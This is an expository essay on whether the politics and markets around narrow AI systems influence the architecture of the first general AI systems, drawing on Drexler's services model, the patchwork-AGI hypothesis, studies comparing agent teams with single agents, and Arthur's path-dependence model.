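# Whether the social and political effects of narrow AI shape the design of the first general AI systems

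## The proposal and what it claims

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems that people encountered before the chatbots of the early 2020s did only one job, such as filtering spam, recommending posts or films, or matching a photograph of a face to a name. Researchers call these systems narrow AI, in contrast to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do roughly the full range of cognitive work people do. Some writers propose that, besides providing a technical basis for AGI, narrow systems change politics, markets and public opinion in ways that influence what sort of AGI engineers build. Some add that AGI may arise from a network of more limited systems instead of one very capable model, in which case laws, markets and technical standards would determine more of its design.

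A narrow AI system can be very good at its one task. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), uses the example of a pocket calculator, which beats everyone at arithmetic and can do nothing else, to separate how good a system is from how general it is. The nearest everyday comparison for AGI is a person, such as an office worker who in one day reads a contract, works out a budget, calms a customer and learns a new booking system.

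The proposal also relies on path dependence, in which an outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as the merits of the options. Railway gauge, the width of the track, is an example. Parliament settled Britain's dispute over gauge with the Gauge Act of 1846. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War. Jedlička (2026) recounts in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the Union's victory did much to make one of them the standard.

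"Architecture" has two senses. Model architecture is the internal design of one trained model, such as the layout of the small neural network that suggests the next word on a phone keyboard. System architecture is the way models, tools, people and rules fit together. At a bank, for example, one program reads a loan applicant's payslip, another scores the applicant, and a clerk approves any loan above a set amount. The bank can replace the scoring model without changing the system architecture.

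The difference can be large. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, on ARC-AGI-3. In this test, an AI must work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions. The same model scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

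### The four links

Written out, the proposal is a causal chain.

1. A narrow AI system has a social or political effect.
2. The effect changes chips, money, law, demand or technical standards.
3. That change alters how engineers design AI.
4. The alteration lasts into the first general systems.

Suppose a benefits office uses fraud-scoring software that wrongly cuts off thousands of families. Parliament responds with a law requiring every automated decision to leave a record that an official can trace step by step. Suppliers cannot get such a record out of one large model, so they split the work among several small programs that log each hand-over. Ten years later, the first AGI has the same divided structure because ministries, auditors and suppliers all know how to work with it. This could happen, but any step could fail. The law might never pass, suppliers might satisfy it with a better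 logging tool without changing the design, or the first AGI might come from a company that never sold anything to a benefits office.

Each story is true only if all its links hold. Someone who gives each of four links a 70% chance, provided the earlier links hold, should give the whole story about 24% (0.7 to the fourth power). But there are many possible stories, through chip exports, procurement, courts and standards, and the general proposal needs only one of them to be true. With five independent stories at 24% each, the chance that at least one is true would be about 75%. Real channels share causes, which would lower that figure, and the inputs here are invented. Still, the arithmetic shows how a person can doubt every particular story and take the general proposal seriously.

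Link 4 is the hardest to establish. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) offers a mechanism for it: once an AI system is part of an institution's infrastructure, the institution finds it easier to improve the existing architecture than to rethink the process without that system, so today's systems affect the design of their successors. The argument covers narrow AI, including recommender systems and fraud detection, but its case for lock-in draws partly on histories of older technologies. The mechanism also fits a bank that keeps upgrading its fraud software better than a laboratory building AGI, which has no such software to upgrade.

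### A weak, a middle and a strong version

How much the chain matters depends on what changes at link 3. In the weak version, politics affects timing and behaviour, for example by delaying a release by a year or leading a model to decline to discuss certain subjects. In the middle version, politics also affects how developers connect systems, including how many models they use, from which suppliers, with what permissions, and where a human has to approve. In the strong version, a different political history would have given the first AGI a different internal design, perhaps something other than the transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all leading language models since 2018.

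Writers easily confuse the middle and strong versions. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) divides AGI into commercial systems, with probabilistic and open-ended designs, and state-grade systems for intelligence and military use. In its account, state-grade systems increasingly consist of modules (specialised sensors, reasoning engines, action modules) under deterministic control. This is a system architecture, though it sounds like a claim about model design, and the reasoning engine inside it could be the same model that civilians use. *High vs. Low AGI* also describes how state programmes adapt commercial advances through hiring, reverse-engineering and espionage, which would tend to make the models alike.

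### Two paths to AGI

*Distributed, decentralized, and democratized artificial intelligence* (Montes and Goertzel, 2019) gives the clearest statement of the idea that ownership decides AGI's form. It describes an industry dominated by an oligopoly of large companies that serve their own stakeholders. Businesses without much capital need AI services they cannot develop themselves, independent developers lack visibility and income, and a lack of interoperability standards holds the field back. Montes and Goertzel propose an open market in which AIs trade services over a distributed ledger (the shared record-keeping technology behind cryptocurrencies), with Goertzel's own project, SingularityNET, as the case study. They argue that this market would be fairer and would help AI evolve into AGI by providing the infrastructure for AIs to coordinate their actions.

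This is a design proposal from people with a stake in the design, not a finding. It starts at link 2, with who owns AI, and isn't based on any particular effect of a face-recognition system or a news feed. It also belongs with the middle version, because an open market changes who connects to whom, but a seller in it could still offer a transformer or any other kind of system. In *The crusade against the oligopolies*, Goertzel treats work on the algorithms of cognition as separate from work on frameworks that keep advanced AGI out of the control of a few selfish parties.

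Economics may rule out the open path before politics can affect the outcome. *All Watched Over* (2026) bases this argument on scaling laws, the regularities by which models improve as developers add computing power and data. If more intelligence takes ever more resources, AI moves into bigger data centres, whereas computers in the 1970s became smaller and more widely spread.

However, a network of AIs does not need many owners. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for Google DeepMind's institute, suggest that AGI may arrive through societies of agents whose collective capacities exceed those of any one model. Gharbawi, in *The gathering swarm*, a post on a Bank of England staff blog, complains that most discussion of AGI assumes a single entity. Both pictures differ from patchwork AGI, in which no member of the network is general by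 itself. Neither requires Montes and Goertzel's market, since one company could run the entire society in its own data centres. Montes and Goertzel therefore need a separate argument for tying decentralised design to decentralised ownership.

### Near-term and long-term AI

Much of the remaining groundwork comes from a dispute over research priorities. By the late 2010s, one community studied privacy, bias and other harms of existing systems while another studied the risks of future superhuman AI, and relations between them were often poor. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that this separation was a mistake, partly because the research directions, policies and collaborations that people develop now could significantly affect long-term outcomes. The design of AGI would be only one of those outcomes.

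In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) distinguish four things that people conflate when they say "near-term": how advanced the AI is, how soon its impacts occur, how certain those impacts are and how extreme they are. Separating the first two reveals a neglected subject, the lasting impacts of systems already in use. Their examples are inequality that today's algorithms make irreversible and privacy norms that data-intensive applications erode. The proposal about narrow AI and AGI also concerns lasting impacts, but on AI technology itself.

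The dispute continued after these efforts. Sætra and Danaher, writing in *AI and Ethics*, listed Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other prominent ethicists among those who attacked two public statements in 2023 about extreme risks from AI. Stix and Maas, in *Bridging the gap*, had sought a truce through the legal notion of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which parties support the same measure for different reasons. Such an agreement may be good policy, but it does not depend on a causal link between narrow AI and AGI, so it is not evidence of one.

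In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, Baum (2020) came closer to stating when the link would hold. He defines near-term AI as AI that exists or has a clear path to deployment, and long-term AI as AI with at least human-level general intelligence. The medium term is the period between them, when developers will build AGI. Under his continuity condition, near-term techniques and social circumstances affect long-term AI to the extent that they persist until someone builds it, and the persistence of either is enough. For instance, autonomous weapons could feed an arms race that continues into the development of AGI.

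Baum then looks at four areas and finds mixed support. The support is strongest for governance institutions, because they last. The United Nations Security Council, for example, still has the permanent members it was given as a result of the Second World War. For cooperation among AI developers, the support is unclear. Armed forces will probably stay involved throughout, though perhaps not as important builders of AGI. The paper doesn't address the technical half of the question, because Baum, whose expertise lies elsewhere, left the section on medium-term techniques as a placeholder. So the paper gives some reason to think that rules and institutions will survive until AGI, but no reason to think that they will or won't affect its design.

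Baum gives the example of the B-52H bomber, which dates from the 1960s and which the US Air Force plans to fly through the 2050s. Algorithms fitted to it in 2020 might run for decades, much as some US nuclear systems were still using 8-inch floppy disks in 2016. This kind of persistence can mislead, because the old software stays in an old aircraft, while link 4 requires the designers of a new system to copy the old one.

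Baum expects a long medium term to weaken continuity. By that reasoning, rapid progress since 2020 strengthens the proposal, because a scandal's consequences have less time to fade before AGI arrives. But rapid progress also weakens it, because laws and chip factories take years to change, and those changes may come too late to shape the first general systems.

The fourth area, corporate development, depends on what Baum calls AGI profit–R&D synergy, "any circumstance in which long-term AGI R&D delivers short-term profits". He worried that it would make AGI harder to govern, because companies would have money at stake in every stage of the research. It also affects design, because research that earns money along the way gives the buyers of each product some influence over the next, whereas patient funders would steer research that earned nothing until the end. Baum left open whether the synergy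 would occur. OpenAI now comes close to it by selling access to models that its president links with the arrival of AGI, although this brings in revenue, not necessarily profit. But its customers are buying a general assistant, so their influence is evidence that general chatbots affect their successors. That effect is related to, but different from, the effect of narrow AI such as face recognition or a recommender feed.

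Jedlička's August 2026 paper objects to scenarios of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence bit by bit as AI takes over work and decisions. Jedlička sees technological determinism in them, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. The feedback loops in these scenarios only ever make the danger worse, and the public doesn't organise, resist or change its mind. Jedlička counters with several social mechanisms and the idea of "foundational imprints", early technical and governance choices that leave lasting traces in later models.

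The criticism that forecasters left out social forces is sound, and it is a reason to expect more possible futures than they described. It does not establish whether those forces affect the inside of a model. The imprints he describes come largely from the training data and later behavioural training of general chatbots, so they fit the weak version and do not originate in narrow AI. He writes only that they "may be transmitted" to successor systems. He also grants that determinists are right to stress hard physical constraints, and calls his historical analogies mainly heuristic.

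### Is the first AGI still to come?

All three versions concern the first general systems, and in late 2026 people disagree about whether these already exist. The leading systems are broad models that companies run as agents, which take a series of actions towards a goal, often with tools. After the release of Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." As AGI Society observed, neither man gave a definition or a test, and no test is generally accepted.

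Two current definitions of AGI differ in how much they require. The stricter dates from September 2026, when Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika launched the DeepMind Institute. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that their launch essay reserves the term for a system with all the cognitive abilities of a human brain. Legg thought it premature to declare success by that standard, though the directors expect the remaining gaps to close soon. Hassabis had already told CMSWire that "all" includes the highest human creativity, such as proposing a breakthrough conjecture as well as solving one.

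The other definition, from *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), is an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of cognitive skills. The test uses tasks adapted from those that psychologists give to people and is scored from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the systems of 2024 and 2025 failed because the definition requires parity across all the skills, and theirs were uneven, strong on knowledge and weak on storing long-term memories. Those results predate Astra.

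Others draw the line between narrow and general AI well outside this range. Musser recalls that Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig announced in 2023 that AGI was already here, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) instead classifies every existing system as narrow AI, including large language models. That is hard to defend for a model that developers now test on software engineering, web browsing, science and office work. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) implies that no such line is purely technical, since each definition involves choices about what to value in a mind.

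Whether the AGI is one system or a combination of several also matters. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. By the company's account, an internal model stronger than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. AGI Society points out that when abilities are spread across several systems, it does not follow that one system has them all. Anyone who counts the whole combination as the AGI is already asking about system architecture.

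How the proposal can be studied depends on how AGI is defined. If the first AGI already exists, historians can examine the record to see whether the effects of narrow AI influenced its design. If AGI is still to come, the systems just before it are general chatbots, and narrow AI can influence its design mainly through laws, factories and standards that it has already helped to change. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes Legg's distinction between minimal and full AGI. Minimal AGI handles the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, while full AGI, which he expects three to six years later, can also do things such as develop new scientific theories. Minimal AGI could therefore already exist, with its design settled, while the design of full AGI was still undecided.

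### What would count as evidence

The weak version requires little evidence. A law or boycott prompted by a narrow system would support it by delaying a general model or changing what that model refuses to do, provided the change lasted into later releases. The case for it would be weaker if models from countries with very different politics behaved alike, or if each new round of training erased the differences. Some influence of this kind is easy to find, so the useful measurements are how large the effect is and how long it lasts.

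The natural way to test the middle version is to compare societies that have access to similar models but different rules or markets. Their general systems might differ in how many suppliers they combine, what each part may do, and where people must approve. Lasting differences that matched the differences in rules would support the middle version. It would be weakened if the systems came to be connected in similar ways despite those differences, or if a single model absorbed the work that used to need a network. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that connections matter a great deal to performance, but not whether politics determines those connections.

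The strong version requires more exacting evidence. Someone would need to find a developer that adopted a different internal design because of a shortage, a law or a funding decision, and trace that pressure back to a narrow system. Rivals that weren't under the pressure would have to have built systems that differed in more than size or tuning. The design would also have to outlast the pressure. If the developer returns to the common design once chips become available again, the change was only temporary. Rivals adopting the same design without any pressure would suggest that it was simply better or cheaper.

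## How a network of limited systems could become generally capable

A large hospital can treat almost any illness, although nobody who works there could do so alone. Receptionists know what each department does, doctors write referrals, and laboratories return results that ward staff can read. A network of limited AI systems would need similar arrangements before its combined abilities amounted to general intelligence.

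### Drexler's services model

The engineer Eric Drexler described such a network in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He pointed out that companies were already selling AI as services, including translation, speech recognition and search, and that many of these ran inside other services. He expected the range of services to grow until it covered almost every task, and called the result Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). Many other people writing about advanced AI at the time pictured a single mind with its own goals.

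In Drexler's model, a network of AI services can become generally capable because one of its services is the development of new ones. Without that service, even a long list would not amount to general intelligence, because someone would eventually ask for something that isn't on it. Drexler's slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), state the claim as "Automated service development is general intelligence". AI research breaks down into tasks, such as choosing a network design, tuning it and testing it, and AI can take over these tasks one at a time. The network can then add the services it lacks without any single system rewriting itself.

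The network also has to find the right service for each request, and Drexler suggests borrowing a method from search engines and recommender systems. A neural network turns each task and each service into a list of numbers, which act as coordinates in a space of tens to thousands of dimensions. Training places services close to the tasks they perform well. To route a request, the system computes the request's coordinates and looks up the nearest services. A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors after scaling each to length one. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and is usually close to 0 for two random directions. By 2017 one algorithm could find the hundred nearest entries among more than ten million in milliseconds, and Alibaba was using it to recommend products.

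Drexler pictures each service as a tile that covers part of this space. A request that no tile covers goes to a slower and more expensive layer, where systems learn a new task on demand. Other systems behind that layer search for new network designs, training methods and data.

### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

In December 2025, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *Distributional AGI Safety* that AGI may first appear as a patchwork of agents with complementary skills and tools, none of them general by itself. Drexler had described something that people would build and guide. Tomašev and colleagues worry more about a version that nobody planned, because a developer who sets out to build a modular AGI can at least add safeguards.

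Their example is a financial analysis report that no agent in the network can produce alone. Agent A, the orchestrator, receives the request and divides the work. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, and Agent C extracts revenue, net income and other figures from the filings. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse trends in the figures. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. For each step, the table adds an invented example of a social choice that could change it.

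| Step | In the financial report | A choice that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists exist | Somebody trains and sells Agent C | A ministry funds document-reading software, or a court forbids training on filings |
| Discovery | Agent A finds B, C and D in a directory | A bank limits A to approved suppliers |
| Routing | A chooses between two agents that can read filings | The customer ranks them by price, accuracy or who pays for mistakes |
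| Splitting | A separates the collection of figures from their analysis | An auditor insists on the separation, or lets one agent do both |
| Exchange | C sends the figures to D | A confidentiality rule stops the figures leaving the company |
| Control | A combines the results | One firm owns A, or the agents trade in a market and a person signs the report |

Almost all of these choices affect the system's architecture, meaning how its agents connect. Only the first affects which models exist, because developers won't train a specialist model that nobody pays for. The patchwork route therefore mostly supports the middle version of the proposal. It matters there because a single model that did all the work internally would have far fewer hand-overs between agents for a law or a customer to change.

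### Cheap specialists and the cost of connecting them

Tomašev and colleagues base much of their case on price. The best general model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy a cheaper one that is good enough. Even if general models became much cheaper, a model customised for one job might still cost slightly less. Demand would then support many specialised models, and developers would put more of their effort into routers, the programs that send each task to a suitable agent.

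Specialist systems can cost less per task than a general model and still be more expensive overall, because connecting them also costs money. Suppose a firm needs 10,000 reports a year, which cost $1 each from a general model and 20 cents each from specialists. The specialists save $8,000 a year, more than the $3,000 it costs to integrate them. If both prices fall tenfold and integration still costs $3,000, the specialists save only $800 in the first year, which doesn't cover the integration.

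*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites two estimates of how quickly the price of a fixed benchmark score has fallen since 2023, by a factor of five to ten a year or by a factor of thirteen. Specialists would still keep their advantage if firms ordered far more work as prices fell, or if integration also became cheaper.

The cost of adoption therefore strongly affects whether a dense network forms at all. Tomašev and colleagues compare agents with electricity and information technology. When firms adopted those technologies, they first spent heavily on reorganising, and measured productivity dipped before it rose. While agents remain expensive to deploy, the network stays sparse and its collective ability stays low. If shared standards removed most of the cost, the network could grow faster than the safety measures around it. Social effects could also raise the cost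 of each connection. After a scandal, for example, buyers might audit every supplier separately, which would favour one large supplier.

### Recognising a patchwork AGI

Nobody would release a patchwork AGI, so a laboratory couldn't test it before release as it can a new model. Tomašev and colleagues propose counting a network as an AGI if it routinely solves tasks that no member could solve alone, across a wide enough range of abilities to be considered general. Observers could track the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete and look for stable groups that exchange a lot of information. The network might reach general capability gradually, as skills accumulate, or suddenly, if somebody introduced a better orchestrator.

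This test would be difficult to apply. Whether an agent can solve a task alone depends on how much computing power it gets, so a network might pass just by using more computing power. Observers would also need records that belong to many companies. Some members of the network might be people, and a network that can hire experts could do nearly anything a company can. Tomašev and colleagues would still call such a network a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and coordinated the work while people did only narrow or physical tasks.

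If the transition has no clear date, historians may be unable to say which laws and markets came before the first general system and which came after.

### The case for a single model

In January 2019, when Drexler was writing, AI systems used different networks to recognise faces, classify images, play Go and translate French. He thought it would be surprising if one architecture turned out to be best for all of these tasks. The following month, OpenAI published GPT-2, an early general language model. Its successors translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions with a single set of trained weights. Specialised language models still exist, but developers usually make them by adapting a general one.

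Some critics had expected this, and the economist Robin Hanson quotes several of them in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a response to Drexler's report. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed to computer vision and language processing, where networks that learned a whole task had beaten systems that engineers assembled from parts. He expected services to arrive first and a single agent to later outperform them at most tasks. Another critic argued that unifying services that need similar abilities would be more efficient, and that combining modules for a new task would itself require a broad understanding of the world.

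That last objection applies to the financial report. Agent A has to interpret the request, identify what a good analysis should contain, and detect when Agent C has confused thousands with millions. A system that could do this for any request would probably be a strong general model that could do much of the other agents' work. The hospital avoids this problem because its receptionists are people. Replacing the orchestrator with a market doesn't remove the problem, since each agent would have to choose what to buy and judge whether the result was any good.

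Hanson connects the disagreement to an older one about "lumpiness", which Bergal (2019), reporting a conversation with him, explains as the extent to which AI advances through a few big improvements rather than slow, steady progress. Hanson, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues had debated this in blog essays in 2008. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights might let one small project improve its own system until it overtook everyone else. Hanson thought ability accumulates in many small pieces, which projects copy and buy from one another, so a single project is unlikely to get so far ahead.

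Drexler's argument concerns the range of tasks that one system performs, whereas Hanson's concerns the size of individual innovations. Since 2019, developments have largely favoured Hanson on innovation but Drexler's critics on range. Genewein and colleagues attribute most gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes that add up, but developers put those changes into models that perform a very wide range of tasks.

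Hanson defends Drexler by comparing AI services with firms. A firm tends to make a part itself when the part needs close coordination with its other work, or when a contract for it would be hard to write. Otherwise it buys the part, and few industries have ended up with one giant firm. Some policies also make firms larger, such as regulations with fixed compliance costs and taxes on trade between firms but not within them. If AI services follow the same pattern, the law will influence how many tasks one system takes on. The comparison is weaker for skills that improve when a model learns them together, because a contract between two suppliers can't reproduce that benefit.

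Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues against limiting AI to giving advice that people then act on. Its economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, under which the steps that aren't sped up limit the speed of the whole process. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the system's speed. The other argument concerns intelligence. A system that can act can also choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which databases to consult, so it can get better results with less data and computation. When acting doesn't help, it can learn not to act and do as well as a system that only gives advice.

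This is a good argument for agents over passive tools, but a network can consist of agents, and Drexler's services include them. The argument counts against the patchwork route mainly where people have to approve each hand-over. The pressure to remove those people would be strong in high-speed trading but weak for an annual report that can wait a day.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, defend the plural route by arguing that intelligence has always been social. They report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 simulate debates among several perspectives within one chain of reasoning, and that these debates help explain the models' accuracy on hard problems. This behaviour increased when training rewarded only correct answers. They conclude that developers should build richer societies of agents. The same finding could support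 the opposite conclusion, because a model that can simulate debates internally has less need for other systems.

Drexler described another internal division of labour, the mixture of experts. In a translation model from 2017, a managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of thousands of sub-networks, which specialised during training without anyone assigning them roles. This division of labour involves no suppliers, contracts or prices, and a court or a customer has no practical way to rearrange it.

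### Teams against single agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations. Each combined one model, one benchmark and one of five arrangements: a single agent; independent agents whose answers are merged in a final step; a centralised team under an orchestrator; a decentralised team that debates; and a hybrid of the last two. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All arrangements had the same tools and task prompts and a matched computing budget.

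| Benchmark | Task | Single agent's success rate | Relative change with a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Entry-level financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| WorkBench | Common office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software faults | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
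| PlanCraft | Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

On average the teams changed performance by −0.3%, but the effect varied widely between tasks. Financial analysis is easy to divide, because one agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. Centralised teams raised the success rate on it from 34.9% to 63.1%. In PlanCraft, by contrast, each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see. The small differences on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified mean little, because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks.

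Kim and colleagues also found that teams of agents tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. If that pattern continues, better models will make teams less useful on existing work, though single agents will start below the threshold on new, harder tasks. Their formula, which uses features of the task and the model, identified the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations they had held back. For a buyer who cares only about performance, the task therefore determines much of the system's architecture, which leaves less room for political influence.

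Comparing a single agent with a team is complicated because a team usually produces more text and so uses more computing power. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) held equal the number of thinking tokens, the pieces of text that a model generates while it reasons. They tested four models on questions that require linking several facts, comparing a single agent with five kinds of team. At every token limit except the smallest, the single agent came first or was statistically tied with the best system. With 500 tokens, it averaged 39.0%, compared with 38.0% for a debating team and 34.2% for a team that split the question into parallel sub-tasks. With only 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, four of the five kinds of team averaged more than the single agent.

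Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that a team passes along. If the team derives M from C, the data processing inequality gives

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. It follows that the best possible error rate for someone who has C is no higher than for someone who has only M. Whoever has C could always write the same messages and then use the team's method of answering.

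The theorem describes an ideal reader, but real models overlook things in long or noisy texts, so a single agent in effect works from a degraded copy of C. The inequality does not guarantee that this copy is as informative as M, so a team that filters and checks the material may do better than the single agent.

The theorem also assumes that M comes from C alone. If Agent B can open a database that the single agent can't, or learned something in training that the single agent never saw, its messages contain information from outside C and the inequality no longer applies. The patchwork hypothesis is about agents with different tools and knowledge, so the theorem doesn't settle its central case.

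### Copies and mixed teams

Genewein and colleagues observe that specialisation in today's AI collectives is often superficial. Developers give copies of one general model different prompts, or let the copies organise themselves. Efficiency gains often come from working in parallel rather than from specialisation. Kim and colleagues' financial teams seem to fit this description, since every agent in a team ran on the same model and the single agent that the teams beat had the same tools.

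Parallel work by copies of one model can be valuable, but it is weak evidence for the patchwork route. If the copies can play every part, the model already has all the necessary skills, so the team would at best be a single-model AGI running many times. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates how many independent agents a debating team is equivalent to. On difficult science questions, the ceiling was 1.24 for teams of one model, however many copies took part, and 1.80 for teams that mixed three model families.

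Parallel work also has limits. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that the average number of tokens used per agent in its application-development tasks was lowest with about eight agents. Adding more raised both that average and the total number of tokens used.

Mixed teams are closer to a patchwork, and the results for them conflict. In *AgentFugue* (2026), up to four different models shared a store of notes while they worked. All improved, the weaker ones by more than ten points and the strongest, Kimi K2.5, by a few. *Multi-Agent Relay Thinking* (2026) reports 72.4% for a mixed team on questions about images, against 70.2% for the best team of copies of one model. But the mixed team also used a different collaboration method, so the mix of models may not explain the whole difference.

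Other experiments found little benefit or none. In *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (2026), even the best way of routing questions among different models rarely beat the base model. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested debates among ten agents, five from each of two models. The mixed team did worse than the better of its two models in six of eight comparisons. Both models had only seven or eight billion parameters, so stronger ones might behave differently.

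*The Interaction Tax* (2026) suggests why the results conflict. Each model family was best at different tasks, so a mixed team had more skills to draw on, but it often lost that advantage when its agents exchanged complete solutions. On a packing puzzle, where faults are easy to locate, all ten debates between different models produced a valid answer, compared with two of ten between copies of the same model. On a number puzzle, where faults are hard to locate, none of the mixed debates succeeded, compared with six of ten between copies. On five of the seven tasks, the step meant to combine proposals copied the best one at least 80% of the time. The teams were mostly selecting a proposal, which a good router could do without any discussion.

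All of these teams consist of general-purpose models from different developers. A direct test of the patchwork hypothesis would build a team from systems that each fail most of the tasks, and compare it with the best single model at the same cost.

### The premise in late 2026

The hypothesis started from the premise that no single model came close to having all the abilities that general intelligence requires. Tomašev and colleagues mentioned models that answered doctoral-level questions but made embarrassing mistakes on easy ones. They added that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person more than about three hours.

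The three-hour limit is obsolete. Genewein and colleagues report that in 2026 AI translated Bun, a 500,000-line program, into another programming language in under two weeks, and that it found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted patches for them. They also list the Navier–Stokes proof. These achievements are all in software and mathematics, where computers can check much of the work, so they are weaker evidence about social understanding or long-term memory.

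Genewein and colleagues still see a fairly broad consensus that today's methods are not enough for human-level AGI. They say these methods lack continual learning, much longer working memory and reliable decision-making in interactive environments. The premise therefore still holds in a narrower form. The best models cover far more of the range than the hypothesis assumed, but by this account none covers all of it.

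The remaining gaps are hard to close by the patchwork route because the leading models share them. A network can make up for one member's weakness only if another member has the missing skill, so if no model can learn continually, combining them won't add that ability. Memory is a partial exception, since ordinary software can store notes. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with software that preserved its reasoning, but that system was one general model with added software. Genewein and colleagues describe similar arrangements in which a model uses a code interpreter or a simulator for calculations.

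Limits on access to data may keep networks in use for longer than limits on ability do. However capable a model becomes, it can't use a bank's customer records or a patient's scans unless their owners allow it. The owners may require the work to be done on a system they control, and share only the results. The boundaries within such a network would follow law and ownership, although the same general model could be running on both sides of each boundary.

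## How an early lead can become permanent

A law or a chip shortage that pushes engineers towards one design may end years before the first AGI is built. The first AGI will then use that design only if engineers have other reasons to keep it. Economists have looked for such reasons in the histories of typewriters, nuclear reactors and car engines. Most of their explanations start from increasing returns, which means that an option becomes more worthwhile to adopt as more people adopt it.

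Increasing returns can come from producers, who learn from each unit they make, or from users, who benefit from choosing what others have chosen. For example, the economic history entry *Path Dependence* explains that a railway gains more from a track gauge when more of its connecting lines use it.

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist Brian Arthur (1983) imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. If one side gets far enough ahead by chance, the remaining drivers join it. A dog running into the road might determine which side wins, and nobody could later explain the result by saying that side was better. Arthur turns this into a mathematical model, which became widely known after he published a journal version in 1989.

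### Arthur's model with numbers

Two designs, A and B, do the same job. Half of the potential adopters naturally prefer A and half prefer B. When an adopter's old machine wears out, they must choose A or B and keep it. An observer who doesn't know when the machines will wear out sees the two kinds of adopter arrive in random order.

Suppose that each kind values its favourite at 10 and the other design at 8, and that every earlier adopter of a design adds 0.1 to its value. If *a* people have already chosen A and *b* have chosen B, the values are:

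- for A's natural adopters, 10 + 0.1*a* from A and 8 + 0.1*b* from B;
- for B's natural adopters, 8 + 0.1*a* from A and 10 + 0.1*b* from B.

The table follows B's natural adopters while 50 people have B and the number with A grows.

| Adopters of A | A's lead | Value of A to them | Value of B to them | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 13 | 15 | B |
| 60 | 10 | 14 | 15 | B |
| 70 | 20 | 15 | 15 | Tie |
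| 71 | 21 | 15.1 | 15 | A |
| 250 | 200 | 33 | 15 | A |

Once A's lead exceeds 20, even the people who would naturally prefer B choose A. Every new adopter then adds to the lead, so B never recovers. The same happens in reverse if B gets more than 20 ahead. Until one of these limits is reached, the lead goes up by one when an A-lover arrives and down by one when a B-lover arrives, like the winnings of a gambler betting on coin tosses. (In a tie, adopters keep to their favourite.)

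From an even start, each design wins half the time, after an average of 441 adopters. If a government orders ten machines of design A before anyone else has chosen, A's chance of winning rises to 31/42, or about 74%. This is because A's lead follows a fair coin-toss process with limits at −21 and 21. The chance of reaching the upper limit first is the starting distance from the lower limit divided by the distance between the limits, which here is (10 + 21)/42.

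By the same arithmetic, even if A wins, the government's order probably didn't decide the outcome. A wins in 31 of 42 cases with the order and would win in 21 without it, so the order is decisive in 10. A historian who knew only that the government had backed A, and that A had won, should put the chance that the order made the difference at 10 in 31, or about a third.

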